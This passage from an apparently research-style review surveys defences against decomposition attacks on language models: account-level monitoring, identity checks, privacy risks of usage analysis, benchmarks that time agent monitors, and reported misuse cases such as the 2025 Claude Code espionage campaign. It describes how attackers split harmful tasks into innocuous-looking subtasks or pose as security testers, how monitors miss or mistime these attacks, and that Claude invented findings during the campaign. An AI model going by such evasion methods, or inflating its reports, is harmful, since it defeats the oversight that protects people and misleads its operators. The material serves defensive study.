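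Another approach is to link requests by their content. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, group related requests from all accounts as they arrive. When a group contains enough moderately suspicious requests, a language model reads them together and decides whether they belong to one campaign. Most requests never reach this stage, so about 99% of traffic has almost no extra delay.

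They tested the system on simulated traffic, counting a campaign as caught if the monitor refused any of its requests.

| Harmless conversations for each harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Harmless conversations with a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Judges conversations separately | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Links conversations | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Judges conversations separately | 55% | 1.47% |
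| 100 | Links conversations | 65.8% | 1.47% |

Linking conversations helped, but a false-positive rate of 1.47% would still interrupt about 400 of every 27,200 harmless ones. The researchers also report that the advantage narrows as harmless traffic becomes very large. A public service probably has far more than 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, so the practical benefit could be smaller than the table shows.

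In a separate exercise, six people who knew fully how the monitor worked spent two months trying to beat it. They exposed weaknesses, and the researchers used these to improve the monitor. To the researchers' surprise, the monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because people reused variations of the same prompt in different sessions and accounts.

An attacker who leaves fewer traces is much harder to catch. Suppose three accounts each ask one harmless question, and the three answers together complete a harmful task. The accounts may belong to one person who will combine the answers, or to three strangers. If the provider's records are the same in both cases, no analysis of those records can tell the cases apart.

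Sun and colleagues use this observation to prove a limit on user-level defences. They consider an ideal monitor that has the complete request history and can identify exactly which part of which harmful task each answer would supply. If attackers can keep trying under new identities and honest users want the same information, even this monitor can't reliably stop the attackers without also refusing many honest users.

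The share of harmless requests a monitor must refuse to stop attacks depends on whether it can recognise honest users. In calculations based on their 91 tasks, Sun and colleagues first allowed the attacker only one attempt. To stop every attack, the monitor had to refuse about 0.8% of harmless requests for the same information if honest users returned under stable identities while the attacker always appeared as a newcomer, and 17.5% if everyone appeared as a newcomer. Allowing repeated attempts removed most of the benefit of recognising honest users.

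This is consistent with the gains that Brown, Bhargav and colleagues found. Their monitor works when an attacker's requests still share recognisable features, whereas the proof assumes they can't be distinguished from other people's. Real attackers probably fall between these two cases. A better language model would help against the careless ones, but a provider would need more information about who its users are, or more control over what they can do with the answers, to stop the most careful.

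### Identity checks and vetted access

Identity checks make new accounts harder to open. Brown and colleagues compare these checks with "know your customer" rules, which require banks to verify their customers' identities. They suggest that AI providers could use those rules to help establish who is behind an account, and may want to make disposable accounts harder to create.

Vetted access gives approved people more freedom on sensitive subjects. For example, a provider might confirm that someone works in a university laboratory before answering their detailed questions about microbes. This can help honest specialists, who would otherwise be among the first people a stateful defence flags.

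Suppose only one vetted user in a million is malicious. The 23 queries that raise the probability of malice to roughly 50% for an unknown user would raise it to only about 1% for a vetted user. The provider could therefore answer a vetted microbiologist's twenty-third question without having to do the same for everyone.

Some people, however, cannot pass such a check because they have no suitable documents, and an independent researcher may have no employer to vouch for them. Others, such as a journalist protecting a source or someone asking about abuse at home, have good reasons to stay anonymous. Criminals, meanwhile, can steal or buy verified accounts, and a person with a real laboratory job can still have bad intentions.

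A provider can meet some of these objections by requiring identity checks only for a few dangerous subjects. Someone who wants help with a letter or a medical worry would not need to show a passport. Sun and colleagues also mention privacy-preserving credentials, which can let people prove they hold a valid credential without revealing their names. If each person could get only one, it would be hard to pose as fifty people. However, these credentials would not reveal a person's intentions, and someone would still have to decide who qualifies.

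Identity checks at one company also don't cover requests sent to another, so if a user splits their questions evenly between two providers, each has only half of the record. *Magnet* therefore argues for monitoring that doesn't depend on the provider. That would require competing companies to agree on how to identify a customer and to share information about that customer's requests. They could limit the exchange to accounts that one of them had already banned, which would expose less about honest users but would miss an attack that looked harmless to each company separately. No exchange would cover the steps an attacker carries out with an open-weight model on their own computer.

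### What the provider has to keep

A stateful defence also has to keep some record of each conversation after it ends. Chen, Carlini and Wagner recognised in 2019 that keeping users' queries longer than necessary creates a privacy risk. Their defence stored compressed pictures, partly to save space, and this also meant that the company didn't have to keep the originals.

The defences for language models differ in how much they reveal about users. The buffer stores up to 30 of a user's most alarming-looking prompts, word for word. For an honest user, these might include a question about an overdose or a violent scene from a novel. Anyone who stole the buffers would have a collection of the most sensitive things people had typed. *Magnet*'s ticks reveal much less, but a reviewer could not use them alone to check whether the model had misread a conversation, and the user would find it hard to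 contest them. A provider could keep everyone's ticks and delete the text after a short time, but older mistakes would then be harder to correct.

The retention period also limits which attacks the provider can detect. If the provider deletes everything after 30 days, it never holds two questions at once from an attacker who asks them six weeks apart. Some business customers arrange for the provider to retain nothing, so a defence that relies on stored prompts can't work for those customers.

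*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system meant to let Anthropic learn from large numbers of conversations without having people read them. One language model summarises each conversation, leaving out private details. The system groups similar summaries, and another model writes a description of each group. The system discards groups that come from too few accounts or conversations, and a final check removes any description that still contains private information. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

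Clio can find misuse that isn't visible in any one conversation. It led Anthropic to ban a network of automated accounts that used the free version of Claude to write spam for search engines. But Clio protects privacy by discarding small groups, which would tend to hide a single attacker with one or two accounts. It is therefore better suited to finding coordinated abuse than to tracking individuals. The published analysis of how people use Claude also left out business customers, including those with a zero-retention agreement.

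Tamkin and colleagues audited the results from 5,000 conversations and found no private information in the final descriptions. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) later showed in *CLIOPATRA* that a determined outsider might still extract some. They built a local copy of Clio, filled it with real public chats and invented medical ones, and added conversations of their own. Knowing only a target's age, gender and one symptom, they could recover the medical history from up to 65% of the invented chats, and nearly all of their confident answers were correct. The share of vulnerable chats fell as the collection grew. A model that checked the descriptions for private information missed major leaks.

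Anthropic acknowledged the risk and said it was exploring better filters and tighter access. In August 2026 it presented a pilot programme that let outside researchers study Claude usage through the system, now called Anthropic Insights. It also reported that independent testers could not identify any users. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the testers' audit didn't consider that an outside researcher, or someone who knew one, could add conversations to the data under study. They doubt that any combination of filters will be enough without a mathematical guarantee of privacy. Their experiment used no real users' medical information, so it shows that the protections can fail but not that they have failed in practice.

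A user-level defence must identify particular accounts, so it gives up part of the privacy protection that Clio aims for. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that systems like Clio could be misused. A government could find dissidents using the same kind of records that a provider keeps to find attackers, by changing the list of suspicious subjects. Providers can reduce this danger by storing less data and restricting access, but they can't remove it while the records exist.

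### Wrongly blocked users

Account-level errors also do more harm than mistaken refusals. A user can rephrase a refused question, but losing an account may mean losing their work and a tool they need for their job. People who depend on the service may also start to avoid sensitive but legitimate subjects.

Chen, Carlini and Wagner set their detector to flag 0.1% of ordinary pictures and noted that a real service might need a lower rate. Even at 0.1%, a provider with a million users, 100 of them malicious, would wrongly flag about 1,000 honest people.

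The usual reply is that a flag need not lead to a ban, since a provider can start with milder measures, as OpenAI does. It could also restrict only the subject that caused concern, so that a wrongly flagged biologist could still use the model to write emails. Because these measures do less harm when a flag is wrong, the provider can act on weaker evidence. With the figures above, though, reviewers would still spend most of their time on honest people, and each review could expose private conversations.

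Appeals help correct mistakes and give the provider information that isn't in the requests. Sun and colleagues point out that blocking a request doesn't tell the provider whether it has stopped an attacker or an honest user. A biologist who appeals can explain the project and show where they work. An attacker can appeal with a false story, so the provider needs a way to check explanations, and the people least able to prove their identity will again find it hardest to get their accounts back.

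## Monitoring agents that carry out the subtasks

When a model only writes text, a person still has to act on its answers, which can give the provider some time to respond. An agent acts through tools such as an email account, a database or a command line, so the harm can happen while it works, and some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone. An alarm after the last step may help an investigator, but it comes too late to prevent harm the agent has already done.

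Agents also give defenders more to inspect. An agent that carries out the subtasks leaves a trace, which is a full record of the user messages, model messages, tool calls and tool results in its run. When a person combines harmless answers by hand, the provider has no record of the combining. A monitor is a second system that reads the trace as it grows and can block a tool call before it runs.

### How often agents complete divided tasks

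DecompBench, the benchmark from *Hidden in Plain Sight*, measures how often agents complete harmful tasks given to them whole and in parts. The researchers cite a 2025 espionage campaign that used Claude Code. They wanted tasks that were plainly harmful as a whole but divided naturally into steps that looked harmless. The tasks also had to be too hard for a weak model without safeguards.

The researchers first listed 335 neutral operations in a simulated company's software, such as querying a database or posting a message. They then wrote 101 templates by hand, each with a harmful goal and a graph of steps. An arrow from one step to another means that the second needs the result of the first. In a graph for planning a party, for example, arrows would lead from finding a free date to booking a room, and from booking the room to sending invitations. Software matched each step to a suitable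 operation, one language model rejected implausible combinations, and another turned the rest into written tasks. The researchers checked all 253 finished tasks.

GPT-4o divided each task into three to nine subtasks, with a mean of six. The agents started every subtask with an empty conversation, so only changes to files, databases and other software carried over. Three guard models that received one subtask at a time labelled about 97% of the subtasks harmless. If the other 3% were spread randomly across the tasks, about 17% of tasks would contain at least one flagged subtask.

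In the table, a divided task counts as refused if the agent declined any subtask. A task counts as completed only if the result passed every check.

| Agent | Refused, whole | Completed, whole | Refused, divided | Completed, divided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 88.3% | 0% | 5.7% | 68.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.4% | 0% | 6.2% | 68.1% |
| GPT-5 | 92.9% | 0% | 9.1% | 64.4% |
| GLM-5.3 | 89.7% | 2.8% | 5.5% | 53.0% |
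| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.7% | 0% | 16.6% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.4% | 0% | 14.6% | 42.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 23.8% | 15.7% | 1.8% | 32.0% |

The differences between whole and divided tasks are far too large to be due to chance. They also depend little on a model's judgement, because ordinary programs made about three-quarters of the checks by inspecting the software after the run.

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol completed fewer divided tasks than smaller, older models from the same companies, but better safeguards explain only part of this. Opus 5's refusal rate was 8 percentage points higher than Haiku 4.5's, and its completion rate was 25 points lower. The researchers attribute many of the other failures to overthinking. Across the seven agents, refusals caused some of the failures on divided tasks, but between 68% and 97% came from mistakes such as malformed commands, which an attacker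 can often get past by trying again.

DecompBench used a lenient test to check that its tasks were too hard for a weak model. It ran Llama 3.1 8B, a 2024 model, with its refusals removed, and the model completed none of the 253 tasks. Much better open-weight models now exist, including GLM-5.3. Someone who removed GLM-5.3's refusals might not need to divide the tasks at all, and DecompBench doesn't measure how many the model would then complete.

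### The harm window

Because DecompBench puts each subtask in its own conversation, a monitor would need a record that covers separate sessions to find the whole attack. Pramod and colleagues studied an easier case, in which one trace contains all the subtasks. Their benchmark has about 6,200 traces:

- 1,164 in which an agent carries out a decomposed harmful task, half of them with unrelated harmless requests mixed in
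- 583 of ordinary multi-step work
- 1,644 in which the agent starts on a harmful task and then refuses
- 2,828 that involve prompt injection

In a prompt injection attack, someone plants an instruction in material the agent reads, such as an email or web page, so that the agent will follow it as though it came from the user. In 947 of the prompt injection traces, the agent ignores the planted instruction, so those traces count as harmless.

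Most earlier tests measured only whether a monitor flagged a harmful trace, while Pramod and colleagues also measured when it did so. They define a harm window that opens when the agent first commits to a harmful action and closes when the agent carries out the overall goal. A monitor gets credit for timing only if its first flag falls inside the window.

Suppose a guest of honour asks an agent to find out where their surprise party is. At message 6, the agent looks up local hotels. At message 14, it says it will open the host's private calendar, which the guest has no right to read. At message 30, it says it will send the guest the address, and at message 31 it does. The harm window runs from message 14 to message 31. A monitor's first flag would be early at message 6 and late at message 32.

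The median window is 10 messages for decomposition attacks and 2 for prompt injection, where the agent usually reads the planted instruction and acts on it immediately.

### What the monitors read and judged

Pramod and colleagues tested 17 monitor configurations. Fourteen were instructions to an ordinary language model, and three used guard models. They differed in how much of the trace the monitor received, how often it gave a score and what it judged. These four show the main differences:

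| Monitor | What it receives | When it scores | What it judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-message | The agent's latest message | After each agent message | The agent's action |
| Sequential | The whole trace so far | After every message | The intention behind all the tasks together |
| Sequential, action only | The whole trace so far | After each agent message | The agent's latest action |
| Extract-and-evaluate | Quotations that a first model call picks from the trace so far | After each agent message | How suspicious the agent's behaviour is |

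The scores run from 1 to 10, and the monitor flags the trace when a score reaches a threshold. The researchers allowed only thresholds at which the monitor flagged at most 10% of harmless traces. The next table gives the results with Gemma 4, a small open-weight model from Google, as the monitor. "In window" is the share of harmful traces on which the first flag fell inside the harm window.

| Monitor | Decomposition: AUC | Recall | In window | Injection: AUC | Recall | In window |
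|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-message | 0.904 | 78.4% | 33.4% | 0.921 | 81.5% | 62.4% |
| Sequential | 0.960 | 95.6% | 16.6% | 0.521 | None | None |
| Sequential, action only | 0.952 | 94.3% | 43.3% | 0.985 | 99.7% | 94.9% |
| Extract-and-evaluate | 0.953 | 93.2% | 49.5% | 0.990 | 99.5% | 90.0% |

"None" means that no threshold met the 10% limit. On decomposition attacks, the sequential monitor had the highest AUC and recall of the four but the worst timing. Extract-and-evaluate had the best timing, but it raised its first flag within the window less than half the time.

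The timing figures also somewhat overstate the monitors' performance. The best threshold for each measure was chosen using the test traces, so a monitor's recall and its in-window share may come from different thresholds. With one threshold fixed in advance using separate harmless traces, extract-and-evaluate fell from 49.5% to 37.8% and the sequential monitor from 16.6% to 3.8%. The action-only monitor fell to 21.4%, below the single-message monitor's 33.4%. The ranking of the designs is therefore less certain than the finding that all of them had poor timing on decomposition attacks.

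### Why the first flag came early

With the threshold fixed in advance, the sequential monitor raised its first flag too early, before the window, on 88.8% of harmful decomposition traces and too late on only 1.1%. It never flagged another 6.3%.

Some of this comes from how the researchers counted. The window always starts with a message from the agent, but the sequential monitor also scores the user's messages, and it often flagged a request just before the agent agreed to it. When the researchers used only its scores for the agent's messages, its in-window share rose from 16.6% to 41.0%, close to the action-only monitor's 43.3%.

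They also examined 21 flags that came more than one message too early. Eighteen were on preparation, such as drafting a deceptive message that the agent had not yet sent. Two were correct, because the steps were already harmful and had been mislabeled. Only one had no harmful content behind it.

It is doubtful that most early flags are errors, because they came on traces that turned out to be harmful, and stopping the agent during its preparation would have prevented the harm. The false-positive rate already measures how often a monitor interrupts honest users, which is the usual objection to flagging too soon. Two monitors that each flag 10% of harmless traces are equally disruptive to honest users, even if one stops attackers much sooner.

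Still, an early flag gives a reviewer less evidence. If the monitor stops the guest's agent while it is looking up hotels, the guest can say they were planning a holiday, and the provider has no evidence to the contrary. A flag on the attempt to open the host's calendar is much easier to justify. The in-window share is best understood as measuring whether a flag is based on a harmful act, and it understates how much harm a monitor could prevent.

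Other researchers aim for early detection. *DreamGuard* (2026) reports that its monitor intervened before the first hazardous action 96.3% of the time on a benchmark called SafetyDrift. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) gives monitors only the steps before the first openly unethical one and has them predict whether the run will end badly. Human annotators scored 0.907 on its F1 measure after the researchers excluded some low scorers, Gemma 3 27B scored 0.839, and three guard models scored between 0.18 and 0.26. If half of the runs are harmful, as the benchmark's paired design suggests, a monitor that flagged everything would score 0.667, so the guard models must have missed most of the harmful runs.

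A monitor can also respond differently as the evidence grows. In *StepSafe*, Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a monitor to choose between letting the agent continue, asking for clarification and stopping the agent. They labelled the step where a risk first becomes visible, the step that breaks the rules and the last step where stopping would still prevent the harm. The monitor was rewarded most for asking a question soon after the first sign of risk and for stopping the agent when it was about to break the rules. Between those two points, it was rewarded more for asking a question, which takes an honest user only a few seconds to answer, than for stopping the agent. Before any sign of risk, it was penalized equally for either response, so the scheme still treats some early flags as mistakes.

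A monitor that interrupts runs indiscriminately can score well if only timing is measured. In tests on five agent-safety benchmarks, ShieldAgent stepped in too late or not at all in only 4.7% of unsafe runs, but it also interrupted 65.3% of safe ones. The larger version of StepSafe had rates of 21.7% and 25.2%, respectively. GPT-5.6 Sol did better than StepSafe on both measures, at 18.0% and 17.5%, but few companies would accept a monitor that interrupted that many safe runs.

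### Why judging actions works for both kinds of attack

The sequential monitor was good at detecting decomposition attacks but did little better than guessing on prompt injection. Every trace in the prompt injection test contains a planted instruction, including the harmless traces in which the agent ignores it, so a monitor that judges the content of the conversation tends to give both harmful and harmless traces a high score. The action-only monitor judges whether the agent obeys the instruction. Its AUC was 0.985, compared with 0.521 for the sequential monitor, although both used the same model and had access to the whole trace.

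This change lowered the AUC on decomposition attacks only slightly, from 0.960 to 0.952. The attack can come from the user in one case and from a stranger's email in the other, but both succeed only if the agent does something harmful.

Guard models had a similar weakness. Llama Guard 4's AUC fell from 0.913 on decomposition to 0.803 on prompt injection, and Qwen3Guard's fell from 0.897 to 0.634. Pramod and colleagues point out that these models have no category for an agent that follows an instruction its user never gave. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) similarly distinguishes harmful content from unsafe tool use, in which an action doesn't fit the tool, the agent's permissions or the source of the instruction. For example, forwarding an invoice is harmless in itself, but unsafe if the request came from a stranger's email.

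### When the agent has already refused

Judging actions was only a partial solution to a related problem. Pramod and colleagues copied harmful decomposition traces up to a chosen point and then had the agent refuse to continue. When the refusal replaced the first harmful commitment, the agent never did anything harmful, so they counted any flag as a false positive.

With Gemma 4, the single-message monitor flagged 28% of these traces, the action-only monitor 47% and the sequential monitor 95%, although all three had thresholds meant to flag at most 10% of harmless traces. The sequential monitor gave the refusal an average score of 9.3 out of 10. It was instructed to assess the intention behind the tasks, and a message that declines because the tasks look like fraud is further evidence of fraud. The other two monitors correctly gave the refusal the lowest score, and flagged traces because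 of the preparation before it.

Other monitors make the same mistake. *StepGuard* (2026) describes a monitor that checks each tool call before it runs. The researchers found that in about a quarter of its 307 false alarms, the agent had encountered something suspicious and handled it safely. Of its 268 misses, 17.5% involved risk that built up over several steps.

Whether a flag on a refusal is wrong depends on how the provider uses it. Blocking the run achieves nothing, because the agent has already stopped. But a provider that keeps account records may well want to know that the user asked for a series of steps towards a harmful goal. One remedy is to score requests and responses separately, so that the provider can record a harmful request without interrupting a safe reply.

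### Rare attacks and false alarms

When attacks are rare, almost every flag from a monitor with a 10% false-positive rate is wrong. If one run in 10,000 is harmful, a million runs would include 100 harmful ones. A monitor with the sequential monitor's 95.6% recall would catch about 96 of them. It would also flag about 99,990 harmless runs, so only about one flag in 1,050 would be correct.

For half of its flags to be correct at the same recall, the monitor could flag only about one harmless run in 10,500. Raising the threshold wouldn't achieve this, because the monitors gave some harmless traces the highest possible score. The researchers tested the single-message monitor and the two sequential monitors on both kinds of attack, with a limit of 2% on the share of harmless runs flagged. In five of these six tests, no threshold met that limit.

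Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, found the same problem at much higher attack rates. With 2% of sessions under attack, a detector with an AUC of 0.879 raised 12 false alerts for every correct one. Its precision ranged from 3.9% to 11.7% when only the share of harmless sessions that resembled attacks changed. In the eleven published evaluations they examined, attacks or other anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test cases.

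False alarms matter less if a flag leads to a second check rather than a block. Suppose a slower and more careful monitor reviewed every flag, kept 90% of the correct ones and dismissed 99% of the false ones. From the same million runs, about 86 correct flags and 1,000 false ones would remain, or one correct flag in 13, which human reviewers could manage. But two models may make the same mistakes about harmless runs, so a real second check might dismiss fewer of the false flags.

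### The cost of checking every step

A monitor can prevent harm only if it finishes before the tool call runs, so speed matters. A monitor that rereads the whole trace after each of 30 equally long messages processes the equivalent of 465 messages in total. Having it reason at length before scoring adds to the delay without helping much. In four comparisons with Qwen3.6 27B, step-by-step reasoning made the monitor write 38 to 113 times as much text, and its AUC on decomposition attacks fell slightly each time. With Gemma 4, the AUC rose by 0.013 to 0.036.

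Reading the agent's activations takes much less computation, since the model produces them anyway. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) built a small classifier that gives a score after every token read or written by Beam, a model made by their company, Reflection AI. Running the classifier on one extra graphics card slowed the system's output by only 0.6% with 64 simultaneous users.

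The researchers divided traces into chunks, each covering one request, action or explanation, and labelled every chunk separately. A refusal that follows a harmful request therefore gets its own harmless label, and the classifier can learn to lower its score when the model declines. The classifier detected 93.1% of harmful chunks, compared with 72.7% for a monitor that used another language model, Kimi K3, to read the text. The researchers had set both to flag at most 5% of a separate set of harmless traces.

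The classifier was trained on more than a million labelled chunks, many of them from the same kind of automated attack as the test, which probably improved its test results. It covers only cybersecurity. Running it requires access to the model's activations, so a company that rents a model through an API would have to rely on the provider to run it.

### What the test traces leave out

Gemma 4 wrote all the agent messages for the decomposition traces used by Pramod and colleagues, and invented the results of every tool call. It was given the harmful goal, so the agent sometimes acted on the goal before the user had asked for everything, which could have made the attacks easier to detect. The researchers rewrote 50 traces without giving Gemma the goal, and the sequential monitor's AUC after the first eight messages hardly changed, from 0.885 to 0.881. Using Gemma as the monitor doesn't explain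 the poor timing either. With Qwen3.6 27B as the monitor, the sequential design put its first flag in the window on 28.1% of harmful decomposition traces, and the best of the fourteen designs reached 53.8%.

The timing results depend on labels from another model, Claude Opus 5, which chose the message where the first harmful commitment occurred. It found no concretely harmful action in 105 of the 1,164 supposedly harmful decomposition traces, and the researchers left those out of the recall and timing figures. GPT-5.6 Sol independently labelled 40 of the traces and agreed on the exact message, or on the absence of one, in 27. A disagreement of a few messages can turn an early flag into a correct one, and many early flags fell shortly before the window. Starting every window four messages sooner raised the in-window shares of five monitors by 14 to 27 percentage points.

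None of the attackers in the main test reacted to the monitor. In a small additional experiment, Gemma 4 reworded finished traces to try to get them past the action-only monitor, and succeeded with 1 of 80. It could change the wording around the harmful actions but not the actions themselves. Pramod and colleagues contrast this with SLEIGHT-Bench, a test in which the agent is the adversary and plans its actions to escape notice. There, a monitor based on Claude Opus 4.6 with a 1% false-positive rate failed to catch 20 of 40 attacks in any of ten trials. An attacker who divides a task and watches how the agent responds has more freedom than Gemma 4 had, but finished traces can't show how much more often such an attacker would succeed.

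## Cases of distributed misuse in deployed systems

Outside the laboratory, attackers can change their plans whenever a model refuses or a provider closes an account. Most public knowledge of such misuse comes from AI companies, which investigate misuse of their own services and publish selected cases. Some of these cases involve decomposition, but in many others people used a model heavily for a harmful purpose without dividing the work to hide anything.

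### The espionage campaign of September 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known case. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into computer networks. The group, which Anthropic calls GTG-1002, targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

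People chose the targets. Software built by the group then directed Claude agents to look for weaknesses, gain access and sort stolen data. A person reviewed the results at a few points, such as before a break-in and before the group decided which data to keep.

According to Anthropic, the system divided each attack into technical tasks that "appeared legitimate when evaluated in isolation". The operators also claimed to work for cybersecurity firms and told Claude it was helping to test defences. Anthropic describes this role-play as the key to getting Claude to take part.

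That makes GTG-1002 a mixed case. In a pure decomposition attack, each subtask is harmless whoever requests it. Much of the work here was harmless only if the network's owner had agreed to it, as in a commissioned security test, and dividing the work into smaller tasks doesn't show whether the owner agreed. A monitor that analysed all the sessions together might still have classified the campaign as a large authorised test.

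It is also unclear how much Claude could have worked out about the campaign. Anthropic writes that Claude carried out tasks without access to the broader malicious context, but also that Claude divided the work into tasks, kept its context across sessions spanning several days and documented the full progress of each attack. Both accounts could be true if different agents had different information, but then some agents would have had enough to reconstruct much of the campaign.

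Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. The company inferred this from the pace of the operation, the number of requests and the pattern of activity, and doesn't explain how it counted units of work. In one of its two examples, Claude works for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. In the other, the ranges are two to six hours and five to twenty minutes. Measured by time, people did about 1% to 14% of the work in these examples, so the estimate probably counts something other than time or includes other work, such as choosing targets.

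Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, reporting passwords that didn't work or presenting public information as a discovery. The operators had to check its results, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Anthropic says it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained. Over the next ten days, it banned accounts as it identified them and notified affected organisations and the authorities. The case therefore supports monitoring behaviour over time, though detection came too late to prevent every intrusion. Anthropic doesn't disclose which signal led to the detection or how long the group had been active.

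Afterwards, Anthropic improved its classifiers for cyberattacks and began prototyping systems to detect autonomous attacks earlier. It also started developing ways to investigate large distributed operations. It published no test of whether these changes would have caught the group sooner.

### Doubts about the evidence

Anthropic attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group but gives no evidence for the attribution. It also published no technical indicators, such as internet addresses, that other organisations could look for in their own records. Martin Zugec of the security company Bitdefender told the BBC that Anthropic had made bold claims without verifiable evidence.

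Anthropic first reported that the attack made thousands of requests per second, but soon corrected this to thousands of requests, often several per second. It cites the rate as part of its evidence that Claude worked autonomously. An ordinary script can also send several requests per second, so the rate is better evidence of automation than of how much Claude decided for itself.

*November cyber roundup*, published by the accountancy body ICAEW, contrasts the case with a Google paper that found existing AI attack tools fairly unsuccessful and still at the testing stage. The two don't necessarily conflict, because one capable group could do much better than most.

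MITRE, a US research organisation, lists the campaign in its public catalogue of cyberattacks and describes the same division into separate tasks. Every technique in the entry cites the same source, so the entry adds little independent confirmation.

Anthropic says it shared information with the authorities, industry partners and affected organisations, so there may be more evidence that outsiders can't assess. Anthropic's later misuse report includes indicators for many cases, which makes those cases easier to check.

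### Job applications and the Las Vegas explosion

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) describes a case of apparently fraudulent applications for remote technology jobs. The users had ChatGPT produce résumés and other application materials for invented candidates. OpenAI couldn't establish who the users were, but their behaviour resembled schemes that others had linked to North Korea.

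Requests for help with résumés and interview answers are ordinary, since job applicants need both whether they are real or fake. There is no sign that these users were dividing a task to avoid a refusal. The pattern of many candidates with similar materials exposed the scheme, and that pattern could be found in a user-level record but not by screening each request separately.

In August 2025, Anthropic described a similar scheme in which the workers seemed unable to write code or communicate professionally without Claude. If so, Claude made a decisive difference without any decomposition or jailbreak.

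In the second case, a rented truck exploded outside a hotel in Las Vegas on 1 January 2025. The driver, a serving US soldier, died, and seven other people had minor injuries. Police later said he had used ChatGPT while planning the explosion, asking it about explosives, ammunition and the law on fireworks. OpenAI said ChatGPT had given him publicly available information and warned him against harmful or illegal activity.

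Many hobbyists and novelists could have asked most of the reported questions, which together look alarming mainly to someone who already knows what happened. The police account contains no evidence that the driver split up a question ChatGPT had refused. He seems to have asked for each fact when he needed it. A defence against decomposition evaluates the combined purpose of a user's questions, whether or not the user meant to hide it. Such a defence might therefore have linked the driver's questions, but it would also have flagged some of the hobbyists and novelists.

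### Which of the 2026 cases involve decomposition

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The table classifies six of them by whether the users divided the work to hide its purpose.

| Case | What the users did | Divided to hide the purpose? |
|---|---|---|
| Developers of spyware and phishing pages in Iran | Asked for harmless-looking web development in small sessions | Yes |
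| Weapons engineers in Yemen | Concealed the product and spread the work over many sessions | Yes |
| Procurement manager in Russia | Asked for price quotes, tender documents and suppliers | No clear sign |
| Hackers in China | Had a lead agent share out work among other agents | No, apparently for speed |
| Russian espionage group | Automated much of its operation, from research to data theft | No clear sign |
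| Operators of fake dating apps | Ran thousands of invented personas | No, but individual chats looked ordinary |

The Iranian case is the closest to the laboratory experiments. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but Anthropic's safeguards "performed less consistently" when the user broke the work into smaller pieces. Anthropic gives no refusal rate for the pieces, so the size of the difference is unknown. The user also worked through free accounts in 16 separate organisations, which could have made the sessions harder to link or could have been a way around the limits on free use.

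Engineers in Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. Safeguards blocked many of their requests but not all. Anthropic found that the engineers had spread the work over several sessions so that no single session revealed their full intent. The engineers also gave several Claude instances different jobs, with one writing code and another reviewing it. Any engineering team might divide work this way, so it isn't evidence of concealment. The engineers test-fired a rocket, but the test apparently failed, and Anthropic has no evidence that they fielded a working weapon.

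The procurement manager was buying goods with both civilian and military uses for Russian customers. Anthropic describes each request as "individually mundane", but the manager also had Claude write briefings that openly described the purchases as a way around European trade controls. The manager disguised the final customer in emails to suppliers but told Claude a good deal about the plan. A filter might have caught the briefings, but a provider would have had to review the rest of the account to find the related purchases.

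The dating apps show that harm can be spread over many conversations even when nobody divides a task. In two weeks, more than 4,700 Claude personas exchanged messages with at least 25,000 people, who thought they were talking to humans. The instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary role-play app, and no single exchange revealed how the operators made money from the deception.

Other cases more closely resemble escalation. Claude refused to write a weekly report on suppressing unrest in China, but after further prompting it produced guidance that named ten private citizens for the authorities to control. In a Malaysian election case, an operator responded to refusals by negotiating milder wording and kept building the same system. Anthropic publishes too little of these conversations to show whether the users escalated by small steps or just reworded their requests and tried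 again.

Some users got around the safeguards by changing models or accounts. In one biology case, a platform serving dozens of researchers sent more permissive models the prompts that Claude would refuse. This could divide a project between models, much as Jones and colleagues did in their experiments, though it wasn't decomposition in the strict sense because each request was sent whole. Anthropic doesn't claim that the researchers intended harm. In May 2026, it banned the accounts it had linked to the platform, but the operator was back within days.

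One political hacker ran a campaign for a month on stolen API keys (the codes that let a program use a customer's account), which mixed the hacker's requests with those of the keys' owners. A user-level defence could have attributed the hacker's behaviour to an honest customer.

### OpenAI's cases and the rise in attacks

OpenAI reported one clear case of decomposition before 2026. The October 2025 edition of *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes Russian-speaking users who couldn't get malicious programs by asking for them directly, so they asked for harmless building blocks of code and assembled them.

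The cases in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) mostly involve heavy use. The operators of one romance scam used ChatGPT to write adverts, translate messages and manage staff. In another case, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and ChatGPT refused. The user later had ChatGPT edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without its help.

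OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes accounts that promoted a fake think tank, apparently to relatively small audiences. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*, published in October, covers Russian and Iranian campaigns. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that the Russian operators had also hired people in Latin America to do research for a front organisation. These employees apparently worked in good faith, without knowing who was behind the organisation. Their position was much like that of a model given one harmless-looking subtask, so the operators had in effect divided part of the campaign among people.

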